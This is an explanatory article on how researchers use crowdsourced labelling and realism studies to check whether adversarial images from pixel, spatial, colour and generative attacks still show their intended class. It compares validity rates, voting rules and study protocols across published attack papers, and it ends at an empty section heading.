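# How crowdsourced labelling is used to check that generated and edited adversarial images keep their class

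## Why edited and generated images need human labels

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known ones are pictures meant to fool an image classifier, a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "bicycle". An attacker who can make it return the wrong label may be able to get past a content filter or a face-recognition gate. But the label is wrong only if the picture still shows what the attacker says it shows. When an attack rotates, recolours or generates a whole image, no formula can check this, so researchers pay people online to say what they see. Their answers determine whether the attack counts as a success, and those answers depend a good deal on how the researchers ask the question.

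### How a pixel limit stood in for a human label

Early attacks did not need human labels because they barely changed the image. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a "hardly perceptible" change to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a network's label for a photograph from the ImageNet dataset could be changed by altering each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

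Their explanation uses a classifier that scores an image by multiplying each of its $n$ pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. If the weights have average size $m$, an attacker who changes every pixel by $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the score, raises the total by $\epsilon m n$. This increase can be large even when $\epsilon$ is small, because $n$ is in the hundreds of thousands for a photograph.

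In attack papers, the attacker may add any change $\delta$ to an image as long as its size, under some standard measure, stays below a limit. In the most common version, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. This rule keeps the attack subtle and also supplies the correct label without a human check, so an altered photo of a panda is still labelled a panda. The reasoning is that an image format discards differences smaller than its precision, so a classifier has no good reason to put two images that differ by less than that in different classes. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged the shortcut, writing that training on such images amounts to replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points.

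Copying an original image's label to its altered version is safe only if no change within the allowed limit alters the class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, with limits of 0.3 and 0.4 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They altered each digit to resemble the nearest picture of a different digit, staying within the limit, and asked a group of people what the result showed. People settled on a new digit for 21% of the images at 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When the researchers made the changes by hand at the 0.4 limit, the figure rose to 88%. People's labels did not change for the unaltered digits. One defence had a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy at the 0.4 limit, assuming the copied labels were correct, but it agreed with people on only 12%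 of the hand-made images.

MNIST is a harsh test of whether a changed image can be given the original's label. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand such large changes. The usual limits on changes to photographs are much smaller, so copying the label is safer there.

The limit also rules out harmless changes. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted one pixel to the left, yet for most images the shift is a large change under any of the standard measures, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Looking for a better distance measure will not make the shortcut work either. If a measure always placed two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes, someone could keep one labelled example per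 class and classify every new picture correctly by giving it the label of its nearest example. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem, which Tramèr and colleagues state as a lemma.

### Three families of attack

Spatial attacks rotate or shift an image without recolouring it. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated each image by up to 30 degrees, shifted it by up to about 10% of its width or height, and searched a grid of 775 combinations for one that the classifier got wrong. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. They kept the range small so that the images would stay visually similar to the originals. Larger rotations can change the class. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals*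 (2021) notes that a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9. Even 30 degrees, though far smaller, is outside the range of 1 to 20 degrees that Shorten and Khoshgoftaar suggest as potentially useful for digits in *A survey on Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (2019). Their survey adds that any image operation will change the label if it is applied strongly enough.

Colour attacks change an image's colours but keep its shapes. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) shifted the hue and saturation of every pixel by the same random amounts, kept the brightness fixed, and tried up to 1,000 shifts per image. A classifier that scored 93.6% on ordinary CIFAR10 images scored 5.7% on these. Their formal definition requires that a person see the same object before and after, but their algorithm only keeps the brightness the same. They justified this on the ground that people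 name things by shape more than by colour, and ran no study to check. That is probably fine for CIFAR10, whose classes are things like ships and frogs, but ImageNet has a class called "green lizard", and it is not obvious what a labeller should call one after its hue has shifted to purple. Colour helps determine the class in other tasks too. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar give the example of blood, which a viewer distinguishes from paint or water largely because it is dark red. Some later attacks limit the colour changes. *ColorFool* (2019), for instance, keeps sensitive regions of the image within colours that people find natural there.

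In a generative attack, the attacker asks an image generator for a picture of some class and searches for an output that the classifier gets wrong. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) did this with digits and faces. Newer versions use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, and steer the steps towards the classifier's mistakes. There is no original photograph to take a label from, and the generator sometimes draws something other than the requested class. *VENOM* (2025) left out labels such as "drake" and "black widow", which the generator handled badly, presumably because each has a more famous meaning than the duck or the spider. With no attack, a standard classifier agreed with the requested label on 72% of images after that filtering and on 40% without it. Those figures reflect both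 the generator's failures and the classifier's, and only a person looking at the pictures could tell them apart.

Steering can also put the wrong class itself into the picture. In *NatADiff* (2025), a diffusion attack, Collins and colleagues kept one of the steering terms weak because stronger settings occasionally did this. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) presents a method intended to keep the main subject intact, which the original NatADiff setting does not explicitly require. The search adds to the problem, because an attacker who keeps only the images that the classifier labels differently from the requested class will collect the generator's errors as well as the classifier's.

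### The oracle and the classifier

To say precisely what a successful attack is, Song and colleagues use two functions. The classifier $f(x)$ returns a label for any image $x$. The oracle $o(x)$ returns the label that people would give, and it has an answer only for images that make sense to people. An unrestricted adversarial example is then any image for which

$$o(x) \neq f(x).$$

The definition does not involve pixels or an original image. The older kind of adversarial example is a special case in which $x$ must also lie within $\epsilon$ of a known image that has the same true label and that the classifier labels correctly. An ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong also meets the definition. An image of pure noise is excluded because $o$ cannot assign it a class. Tramèr and colleagues have their oracle return a separate "garbage" label for such images.

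Attackers usually have an intended label $y$, which is either the class of the original image or the class they asked the generator to draw. They want people to assign the image that label, so that $o(x) = y$, while the classifier assigns a different one, so that $f(x) \neq y$. Suppose a generator asked for a 3 draws a clear 5, and the classifier labels it 5. The attacker's software records a success because $f(x) \neq y$, but the classifier is right, since $o(x)$ is also 5.

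Nobody can compute $o$, so a crowd study approximates it by showing each image to a handful of people and using a rule to turn their answers into one label. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) write in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that once an attack may leave the neighbourhood of a labelled picture, human judges have to evaluate each image to obtain its true class. Classifiers hardened against attack cannot replace these judges because they do not yet see as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik and Sipper (2026) showed people images built to make pairs of classifiers disagree. Four robust classifiers, none of them used to build those images, predicted the human answers better than chance but less well than the majority answer of other participants did. Another 17 robust models showed the same pattern.

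### Three claims that papers often merge

A paper that says its images "look fine to humans" may be claiming any of three things.

The most modest requirement is that people still give the image its intended label, which is all that many real attackers need. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past an automated copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or add a large border, and viewers will not care as long as they can still watch the fight.

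A different claim is that people cannot tell that the image was altered. This matters when someone is watching for an attack. In another of Gilmer and colleagues' cases, people on a banned list try to walk past face-recognition cameras while security staff look on, so a disguise has to pass for an ordinary face. The weaker version of the claim is that the altered image looks unremarkable on its own, and the stronger version is that people cannot spot the change even when they see the original beside it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would strictly need the stronger version and could not find a compelling example.

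The most demanding claim about an image's class is that no competent person would doubt it. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest based on this claim, using pictures of birds and bicycles. An attack counts only if every judge agrees that the image is unambiguously a bird or unambiguously a bicycle. A blurred shape that three out of five people call a bird would keep its label under a majority rule but fail in this contest.

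Evidence that an image looks natural may not show that it has kept its class, or vice versa. A dog recoloured purple is still a dog, but people can see that the image has been edited. Hosseini and Poovendran observe that images from a generative network can look natural yet belong to a different class from the attacker's starting image. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) treats label and appearance as separate conditions in its definition, but many papers ask workers about only one and report the answer as if it settled both.

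### From posting to payment

Most of the people who judge the images come from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific, websites where anyone can post a task and pay workers a small sum to complete it. The study by Fazlija and colleagues describes this process in unusual detail.

The researchers post a short advertisement on Prolific that does not reveal what they hope to find. The platform offers the job only to people who have reported normal colour vision and fluent English. It does not tell them about these conditions, because workers who knew them might misreport to get in. Workers who accept must first read five colour-blindness plates correctly. They then see six pairs of pictures, each with one edited image and one untouched image, and must identify the edited one in at least five pairs. The main task follows, with 106 images: 50 real images, 50 produced by the attack and six attention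 checks, such as a picture with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The whole process takes about 18 minutes and pays £2.70, at a base rate of £9 an hour. Workers who fail the entry tests, or two or more of the attention checks, are paid less, and the researchers discard their answers. The team invited 128 people to its first experiment and got usable answers from 74.

Fazlija and colleagues asked people how real each picture looked. A labelling study works in much the same way but asks what each picture shows, usually with one button per class. Many labelling studies are far simpler than theirs, with no entry tests and a few workers per image. Either way, the researchers get several answers for each picture and must decide how many have to match the intended label for the picture to count as valid.

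### Fooling rate and validity rate

The fooling rate is the share of attack images that the classifier assigns to a class other than the intended label, and a computer can calculate it in seconds. The validity rate is the share of images shown to people that pass the study's test for keeping the intended label.

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 images and the classifier gives 900 of them a label other than the intended one, a fooling rate of 90%. Researchers show those 900 to workers, who agree that 720 still show the intended class, a validity rate of 80%. The attack has therefore succeeded on 720 of its 1,000 images, or 72%. A paper that reports only the 90% fooling rate also counts the 180 images that did not pass the workers' check.

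## The view that a majority of labellers decides

The simplest human check asks several people what a picture shows and takes the majority answer as its true label. It tests only the most modest of the three claims, that people still give the image its intended label, and ignores whether the picture looks edited. The case for this check is that human judgment is the only standard for a classifier's mistakes. A handwritten 4 is a 4 because people read it as one, and engineers train a digit classifier to reproduce those readings, so the classifier is wrong exactly when it departs from them. The argument is stronger for a generated picture, because if most viewers see a woman's face in it, there is no real person who could turn out to be a man.

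Asking several people guards against slips. Suppose each worker reads a picture correctly 90% of the time, and one worker's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. The chance that at least three workers out of five are right is then

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.9)^k(0.1)^{5-k}\approx 0.99.$$

Fazlija and colleagues include a similar rule in their formal definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. They write $P_H(y \mid x)$ for the share of people who would give image $x$ the label $y$, and treat the label with the largest share, $\arg\max_y P_H(y \mid x)$, as the image's class. An edited image keeps its class if it has the same top label as the original. The majority view includes this condition but not their separate condition on appearance.

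Researchers who hold this view differ slightly on how realistic a picture has to be. For Song and colleagues, the oracle is defined only for images that look realistic to people. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, extend it to any image with a recognisable class, so a smeared 7 that nobody would take for real handwriting still counts as a 7. Song and colleagues' motivating example fits this wider definition quite well. An attacker could replace a stop sign with one in a different font or a smaller size, which would be dangerous as long as drivers still read it as a stop sign.

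### Five workers per picture

Song and colleagues ran the study that later papers usually cite. They trained a generator that turns a class and a list of random numbers into a picture, then searched over the random numbers for pictures that a classifier got wrong. As a safeguard, the search could also use a second classifier, trained alongside the generator, to favour pictures that looked like the intended class. For the MNIST digits, they gave this safeguard a weight of zero. That left only the generator's training to make the pictures show the intended digit, so people had to check whether they did.

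Each picture went to five MTurk workers, and the majority vote became its true label. A worker saw ten pictures per task, each with a button for every class and an "N/A" button for pictures that did not look legitimate or fitted no class. As a clean-image control, the researchers also had workers label ordinary MNIST digits in the same way, and 99.6% of the majority votes were correct. This shows that the workers could read digits and were paying attention. It is weaker evidence about how well a vote works on distorted digits, where honest readers may disagree.

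Besides MNIST, the researchers used SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed by Google Street View, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that they sorted into female and male. They chose these datasets because they considered them easier and less ambiguous for workers to label than datasets with more complicated labels, such as CIFAR10.

Song and colleagues first attacked two certified defences, which are classifiers with a mathematical guarantee against small pixel changes. For each defence they made 1,000 pictures of every digit, keeping only those that the classifier got wrong. Every picture therefore fooled the classifier, and the result depended on the workers' votes. The validity rate was 86.6% against a defence by Raghunathan and colleagues and 88.8% against one by Kolter and Wong. The guarantees limited attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.1 to a success rate of 35% against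 the first defence and 5.8% against the second. Song and colleagues note that they have not broken these guarantees, which never covered pictures generated from scratch.

The 1s lowered the averages. Workers recognised about 96% of the intended 8s, but only 48.3% of the intended 1s against the first defence and 57.3% against the second. Without the 1s, the overall rates would have been about 91% and 92%. A 1 is a single stroke, so presumably a little extra ink can turn it into something else. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, saw the same weakness in other attacks. When they made two older methods strong enough to fool a hardened classifier on most pictures, most of the 1s took on the shape of the digit that the attacker wanted the classifier to see.

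Song and colleagues argue that, under some strong assumptions, a generator is steadier than a classifier, because it turns a short list of numbers into a large picture while a classifier turns a large picture into a few scores. They conclude that when the two disagree about a picture, the classifier is more likely to be wrong. The votes are consistent with this for most digits, but for the 1s against the first defence, workers rejected the generator's label slightly more often than they accepted it.

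The count is stricter than the definition $o(x) \neq f(x)$ in one respect. If the generator is meant to draw a 1, but the workers see a 7 and the classifier outputs a 4, the classifier is wrong. The study still counts the attack as a failure because the picture did not keep its intended label. That seems right for measuring an attacker's control over the picture, though it undercounts the classifier's mistakes.

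In a second experiment, the researchers attacked classifiers hardened by adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. This time they chose in advance the wrong class that the classifier should give (the target class), and made 100 pictures for each pair of intended and target classes. Workers confirmed the intended label for 85.2% of the MNIST digits, 84.2% of the house numbers and 91.1% of the faces. When the researchers added a little optimised noise to the pictures, the confirmed share barely changed for MNIST (85.0%), rose to 91.6% for house numbers and fell to 86.7% for faces.

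The highest result, 91.1% for faces, comes from the easiest test. Workers choosing at random between "female" and "male" would match the intended label half the time, compared with a tenth of the time for digits. The figure is also based on far fewer pictures, because there are only two pairs of classes for faces and 90 for digits.

Song and colleagues removed those of their MNIST pictures that had failed the vote before testing whether the rest also fooled other classifiers. Those classifiers were right between 77% and 95% of the time on the remaining pictures (without added noise). If Song and colleagues had kept the failures, a classifier would have been marked wrong for correctly reading a 7 in a picture that was meant to show a 1.

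### Single judgments and votes

Dunn and colleagues trained the generator itself to fool the classifier, which makes a human check more important because the generator can succeed by producing an image of the wrong class. In their early attempts, almost all the images soon fooled the classifier, but they looked noticeably unrealistic, and the researchers worried that the correct labels might have changed. They therefore rewarded the generator for fooling the classifier on only about one training step in ten and used the other steps for ordinary training for realism.

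The researchers paid MTurk workers to label the generated MNIST digits, collecting 100 judgments for each pair of intended and target class. In the untargeted attack, where any wrong answer from the classifier counted as a success, about 80% of the images kept their intended label. The targeted attacks also averaged 80%. One pair is missing from the results because the generator produced no 0 that the classifier labelled as a 1. To save money, the researchers ran the labelling for only one of the five certified classifiers they attacked, the one by Wong and Kolter. When they repeated it for an ordinary classifier with no defence, the untargeted figure was 90%, probably because a defended classifier is harder to fool without making the image look more like another digit. If so, a validity rate applies only to the attack and classifier it was measured on, and a rate measured on a weak classifier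 should not be assumed to hold for a strong one.

Dunn and colleagues call their 80% "roughly comparable" to the 88.8% that Song and colleagues reported against the same kind of defence. But Song and colleagues counted pictures after a vote of five, whereas Dunn and colleagues describe no vote, and their figure appears to be a share of single judgments. If each worker had an 80% chance of reading any given picture correctly, a vote of five would raise the rate to about 94%, and the newer attack would have done better than the older one. If instead 80% of the pictures were clear to everyone and the rest to nobody, a vote would leave the rate at 80%, and the newer attack would have done worse.

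Whatever the counting rule, asking people to label the images can change the result by a large factor. Dunn and colleagues point to an attack on MNIST by Sharif and colleagues, whose success rate fell from 8.34% to 0.83% after filtering for digits that people were likely to understand. They also criticise Wang and colleagues for assuming, in another generative attack, that every generated picture keeps its label.

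Zhang and colleagues took 20 MNIST digits from each class and tried to make a classifier mistake each one for each of the nine other digits, which gave 1,800 pictures per attack. Before asking five people to classify the pictures, they adjusted the strength of every attack so that about 90% of its pictures would still show the original digit. The people recognised that digit in 92.6% of the pictures from the new attack, and in 88.4% to 90.1% of those from three older ones, including a spatial attack, which shifts pixels. These figures mostly confirm that the adjustment worked, rather than showing how well each attack preserves a digit.

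The adjustment makes the fooling rates easier to compare, since any attack can fool more classifiers by damaging its pictures more. With validity roughly equal, the new attack fooled the hardened classifier every time, partly because one step discards pictures that fail to fool it. The older attacks fooled it between 25% and 30% of the time. Around 70% or more of their labelled pictures never fooled the classifier, so the labelling gives little information about the ones that did, which are also the most likely to have changed class.

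### Labelling studies of diffusion attacks

*Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) probably contains the most careful labelling study of a diffusion attack. Its method, ScoreAG, can edit an existing photograph or generate a new picture from noise. Sixty people hired through Prolific labelled 200 CIFAR10 pictures, 50 of each of four kinds: untouched photographs, edited photographs, generated pictures with no attack, and generated pictures steered to fool the classifier. They could also answer "Other / I don't know". They saw the attacked pictures first, so that the clean ones wouldn't influence their answers, and the majority vote of all 60 decided each label.

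The votes were correct for every untouched photograph and for 94% of the edited ones, although the classifier got only 2% of the edited ones right. The votes were also correct for 94% of the pictures generated without the attack, but for only 70% of those generated with it. Kollovieh and colleagues conclude that keeping the class is harder when generating a picture than when editing one.

That conclusion is plausible, but the samples are small. With 50 pictures, the 95% confidence interval around 70% runs from roughly 56% to 81%. The drop from 94% to 70% may have occurred because steering damaged the pictures, or because the researchers kept only pictures that the classifier got wrong, which would concentrate the generator's ordinary failures. Both figures also come from fairly gentle settings. The edits were on average 36% larger than one common limit on pixel changes, and the steering was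 the weakest of the four strengths that the researchers plotted. They report a noticeable decline in image quality at the strongest one.

Kollovieh and colleagues argue that a human study should be standard for attacks of this kind, and say that none of the unrestricted attacks they compared with theirs had one. In their literature review, Fazlija and colleagues give a slightly less bleak picture. They list, as examples, seven attack papers that used human raters, six that relied on automated measures alone (*ColorFool* is one) and three that did not evaluate image quality at all. They add that the automated measures predict human perception poorly. The reviewers chose which papers to cite, so the proportions are only a rough guide to the field.

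Not all of the seven asked people for labels, because "human raters" covers any question put to a person. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023) describes a survey of 87 people about how stealthy the altered pictures looked. *VENOM*, one of the newer attacks, defines an adversarial example by what people see in it, but lists only automated measures for judging its pictures. It also used a classifier to filter out labels that the generator handled badly, which left 466 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

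### From ten classes to a thousand

None of these labelling studies gave people more than ten classes to choose from:

| Study | Pictures | Classes to choose from | People | Rule | Intended label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Generated digits and faces | 10 digits or 2 genders | 5 per picture | Majority | 84% to 91% |
| Dunn and colleagues | Generated digits | 10 digits | 100 judgments per pair of classes | Apparently single judgments | 80% |
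| Zhang and colleagues | Altered digits | 10 digits | 5 | Share recognised | 92.6%, after tuning to about 90% |
| Kollovieh and colleagues | CIFAR10 photographs, edited or generated | 10 objects and animals | 60 | Majority | 94% edited, 70% generated |

Three of the teams also attacked ImageNet classifiers, but none asked people to label the resulting images. Dunn and colleagues fooled an ImageNet classifier more than 99% of the time but reported no validity rate. Their main ImageNet experiments, which aimed to make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer, typically cut an automated quality score from 70 to 12, so it is far from clear that the pictures kept their class. Zhang and colleagues instead showed people an original photograph beside its altered version and asked which one a computer had modified. Their results tables use "Human Anno." both for answers about a picture's class and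 for answers about its appearance. Kollovieh and colleagues only asked people to label CIFAR10 images, partly because, they say, high-resolution datasets usually contain many classes that only experts can tell apart.

The main difficulty for the majority view is that workers can share the same mistakes. Voting removes mistakes that workers make independently but reinforces those they share, so hiring more people does not solve the problem. Kollovieh and colleagues illustrate their method with an ImageNet photograph of a tiger shark. Removing a small fish from the scene makes the classifier call it a hammerhead. Suppose only 40% of workers can recognise a tiger shark and the rest all pick the same wrong species. A majority vote among five workers would then be right about 32% of the time, and a vote among 60 only about 4%.

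The argument that people's answers define the class is also weaker here. It works for digits, because a digit means whatever readers take it to mean. A photographed shark, however, belongs to its species whatever most workers call it, and a marine biologist who disagrees with them is probably right. A supporter of majority voting could reasonably restrict the vote to experts, or merge the species into "shark" and ask about that. But if the species were merged, the test would not detect a confusion between two sharks, which is the error in this example.

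Many photographs also have more than one correct label. Fazlija and colleagues exclude these from their definition, because an attacker could otherwise claim success by moving the classifier from one correct answer to another. The diffusion attack *NatADiff* can run into this problem because it guides the generator partly with a prompt that deliberately names both the true class and the attacker's target class. The aim is a picture that has features of the target class but that people still recognise as the true class. In one example, the classifier should call a burger a banana. If the picture contains both, "banana" is also a correct label, even when most labellers choose "burger".

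Researchers could make an ImageNet study practical by offering just three answers: the true class, the attacker's target class, and neither. Labellers would not have to search a list of a thousand names, and their answers would show whether a picture had turned into the target class, which is the failure that matters most for an attack like this one. However, listing the true class gives labellers a hint. Someone who would never have come up with "tiger shark" can still pick it over "banana", so a high score would be evidence only that the pictures resemble their true class more than the target class, not that people would have named the true class without help.

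A clean-image control can partly separate errors caused by workers' ignorance of the labels from errors caused by an attack. If workers named 60% of untouched ImageNet photographs correctly and 55% of the attacked versions, most of the errors on the attacked versions would come from the difficulty of the labels. On CIFAR10, where people got every untouched photograph right, Kollovieh and colleagues could attribute the 6% loss on edited photographs to the edits. Generated pictures have no untouched originals, so the nearest substitute is a set of pictures from the same generator with the attack switched off.

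## The view that the image must pass as unedited

A labelling study is hard to run with a thousand classes, because many workers could not name a tiger shark, for example, even in an unedited photograph. Some attack papers instead have workers compare the attack image with a real one and choose which looks more realistic. Workers can do this without a list of classes or the knowledge to tell them apart. The comparison reflects a stricter view of what an attack must achieve, which is that nobody who sees the image should suspect tampering.

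The practical argument for this view is that people can stop an attack they notice. A moderator who sees a photograph with smeared colours can remove it, even if it still clearly shows a dog and whatever label the classifier gave it. For example, Song and colleagues' generated digits succeeded against one certified defence 86.6% of the time. An ordinary pixel attack succeeded 86.0% of the time when it could change each pixel by up to 0.31, but its images looked obviously altered. Because the success rates are so close, only a question about appearance separates the two attacks.

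Another argument is that if people cannot tell an edited picture from the original, they must give both the same label, so a labelling study is unnecessary. If they would call the original a beetle and the edited version a kitchen scale, they could tell the two apart by what they show. This reasoning is sound for pictures that viewers truly cannot distinguish. It is weaker when viewers are asked which picture looks more realistic, because a flawless photograph of a different insect would also look realistic.

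Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) write in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* that an attack image should "look like" its original. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) apply the same requirement in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* when they fault Hosseini and Poovendran's hue-shifting attack because people can easily spot its images.

### A test from computer graphics

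The attack papers took their paired realism judgment from work on image colourisation. Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Colorful Image Colorization*, trained a network to colour black-and-white photographs. A car could be red or blue, so distance from the true colours is a poor guide to how convincing the result looks. They therefore showed MTurk workers a recoloured photograph next to the original and asked them to pick the one with fake colours. Each image stayed on screen for one second, and workers then had unlimited time to answer. Each session had ten practice pairs, with feedback, and 40 scored pairs.

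The recoloured version fooled workers in 32% of trials. A perfect method would score 50%, because workers would be choosing between two identical pictures. To check attention, one trial in ten used colours copied from a random photograph, and workers spotted these 87% of the time. Some of the network's pictures scored above 50%, often because the original had unusual colours or a poor white balance. Workers seem to have chosen whichever picture looked more typical.

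Researchers then applied the test to image translation, which turns one kind of picture into another, such as a map into an aerial photograph. In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) used it with about 50 workers per method. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) used it again and suggested that such studies may be the gold standard for judging graphical realism. Jun-Yan Zhu worked on both translation papers and co-wrote the spatial attack paper by Xiao and colleagues, which cites the colourisation and translation studies as the source of its protocol.

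### Bending an image

The attack by Xiao and colleagues, called stAdv, moves pixels without repainting them. A rotation moves the whole picture together, but stAdv gives each pixel $p$ its own small displacement $(\Delta u_p, \Delta v_p)$. It searches for displacements that fool the classifier while keeping the following penalty low:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}=\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{N}(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

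Here $\mathcal{N}(p)$ is the set of pixels next to $p$. The penalty rises when neighbouring pixels move differently, so the picture bends smoothly instead of breaking up. Shifting the whole picture sideways adds no penalty. This penalty replaces the usual pixel limit, but the formula doesn't guarantee that people won't notice the bending, so the attack needed a user study.

The researchers made 600 attack images from ImageNet-like photographs. MTurk workers saw each one beside its original for two seconds, then chose the more realistic picture with no time limit. Each worker could do at most 50 trials, and each pair received about five answers. The 93 workers gave 2,740 answers and chose the attack image 47.01% of the time, with a margin of ±1.96 points.

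Xiao and colleagues conclude that their images are "almost indistinguishable from natural images". That seems fair on average, although the interval stops just short of 50%, so workers did slightly better than chance. The average could also hide a few bad images. If everyone spotted the distortion in 6% of the images and nobody could see it in the rest, the score would still be 47%. Xiao and colleagues describe no practice pairs and no obvious fakes to check attention, though the colourisation study had both. Careless answers would have moved the score towards 50%, the score of a perfect attack.

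### Colours, textures and faces

Bhattad and colleagues tested two attacks on ImageNet photographs. The colour attack, cAdv, removes an image's colours and uses a colourisation network to add new ones. The network takes "hints", small patches of colour at chosen points, and the attack adjusts these until the classifier mislabels the image. To keep the result believable, cAdv starts with true colours in regions where the network is confident, such as a grey road, and makes its larger changes where many colours would be plausible, such as on an umbrella. The texture attack, tAdv, takes texture from a photograph of the class the attacker wants the classifier to output.

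Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2017) had tested the colourisation network for realism in *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors*. They showed workers a real and a recoloured photograph one after the other, for a second each, and asked which was synthetic.

Bhattad and colleagues showed workers each pair of images for three seconds and gave them five minutes to pick the realistic one. They used the same 200 attack images for every attack, made 600 pairs per attack, and had at least ten people judge each pair. They excluded anyone who finished in under 30 seconds. Altogether, 598 workers completed at least one round.

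The headline scores are 0.476 for cAdv and 0.433 for tAdv, where 0.5 means workers could not pick out the attack image. Each is the highest score among the four settings the researchers list for that attack, and the lowest were 0.427 for cAdv and 0.406 for tAdv. The best-looking version of cAdv was also easier to defend against. After JPEG compression, a simple defence that can remove an attack's changes, it fooled the classifier 38% of the time, compared with 52% for the version with the freest choice of colours.

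The researchers also tested an ordinary pixel attack at three strengths. With small changes it scored about 0.50. Its score fell to 0.355 when they loosened its limit so that the largest change in an image averaged 0.21, and to 0.332 when that average was 0.35. The best-looking cAdv images had even larger peak changes, averaging 0.43, but still scored 0.476, so the size of the largest pixel change is a poor guide to what workers notice.

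However, many of the pairs seem to have shown two different scenes, with workers choosing partly by subject. The scores varied widely with the subject of the photograph. For one version of cAdv, workers chose the attack image 65% of the time when it showed a merganser (a kind of duck) and 30% of the time when it showed a photocopier. The gap was even wider for the small pixel attack, 75% against 27%, though its changes were hard to see at all. If every attack image had appeared beside its own original, a preference for one subject would have cancelled out. The 200 images could also have formed only 200 such pairs, not 600. Pairing different scenes would pull the averages towards 0.5 and make the attacks look harder to detect than they are.

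The same results list stAdv at 0.470, which matches the original study's 47.01% to three decimal places. The agreement is close enough that Bhattad and colleagues may have copied the earlier figure rather than measured it again.

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) attacks face verification, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The attack edits one attribute of a face, such as by adding glasses or changing the hair colour, and tunes the edit until the system mistakes the face for somebody else's. In a user study that closely follows the one for stAdv, workers saw the original and the edited face for two seconds, then chose the more "reasonably-looking" image.

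At the strictest setting, which demands a very close match to the other person, workers chose the edited face 39.14% of the time, compared with 30.27% for faces altered by a pixel attack called CW. Qiu and colleagues gathered 2,620 answers from 77 people and describe 39.14% as close to the 50% expected from guessing. That is generous, since chance could hardly produce an 11-point gap with so many answers. They also attach a margin of ±1.96% to every score, as do Xiao and colleagues, which is odd because 1.96 is the multiplier in the usual formula for a 95% interval. If the answers were split equally between the two attacks, the margin should be about 2.6 points, which still leaves a clear difference between their scores.

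A looser setting raised the score to 45.42%, but the strict setting was better at fooling commercial face-verification services whose internals the researchers could not access. The version of cAdv that looked best to people was also not the one that worked best against other systems. Reporting a realism score from one setting and a fooling rate from another can therefore make an attack look better than any single version of it is.

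The question in this study also allows for visible edits. Anyone who sees a face with glasses beside the same face without them knows the pictures differ. A score near 50% means the glasses look natural, but it is little evidence of whether people could see the change.

### Generated digits

An image generated from scratch has no original to compare it with, so Song and colleagues paired each of their attack digits with a random real one from MNIST and asked workers to identify the synthetic digit. For comparison, they ran the same test on an ordinary pixel attack, after raising the limit on its pixel changes until it fooled the certified defences about as often as their own attack did.

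Workers spotted 76.8% of the generated digits made to fool the defence by Raghunathan and colleagues, and 78.2% of those made to fool the defence by Kolter and Wong. Images from the pixel attack were easier to spot, at 92.9% and 87.6%. Most pictures from these attacks passed the labelling study, so the attacks do well under the majority view, but they do rather badly if images must pass as unedited.

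Dunn and colleagues made the task harder for workers. After looking at some real MNIST digits, each worker saw ten pictures, nine real and one generated, and had to pick the one most likely to be generated. A bonus for each correct answer nearly doubled the pay, and a minimum time per question discouraged fast clicking. About 50% of the generated digits went undetected. If workers had been unable to tell them from real digits, they would still have picked them one time in ten by chance, so the best possible score was 90%.

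Dunn and colleagues also tested digits that the same generator made before it was trained to fool the classifier, using only those the classifier happened to get wrong. About 53% of these went undetected. Training the generator to attack therefore lowered the score by only about three points, and most of the flaws that exposed the digits were present before that training. A better generator might raise the score considerably with the same attack.

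They repeated the test with pairs to compare their work with that of Song and colleagues. Workers judged the generated digit to be the more realistic of the two 24% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the earlier attack.

### Putting the studies on one scale

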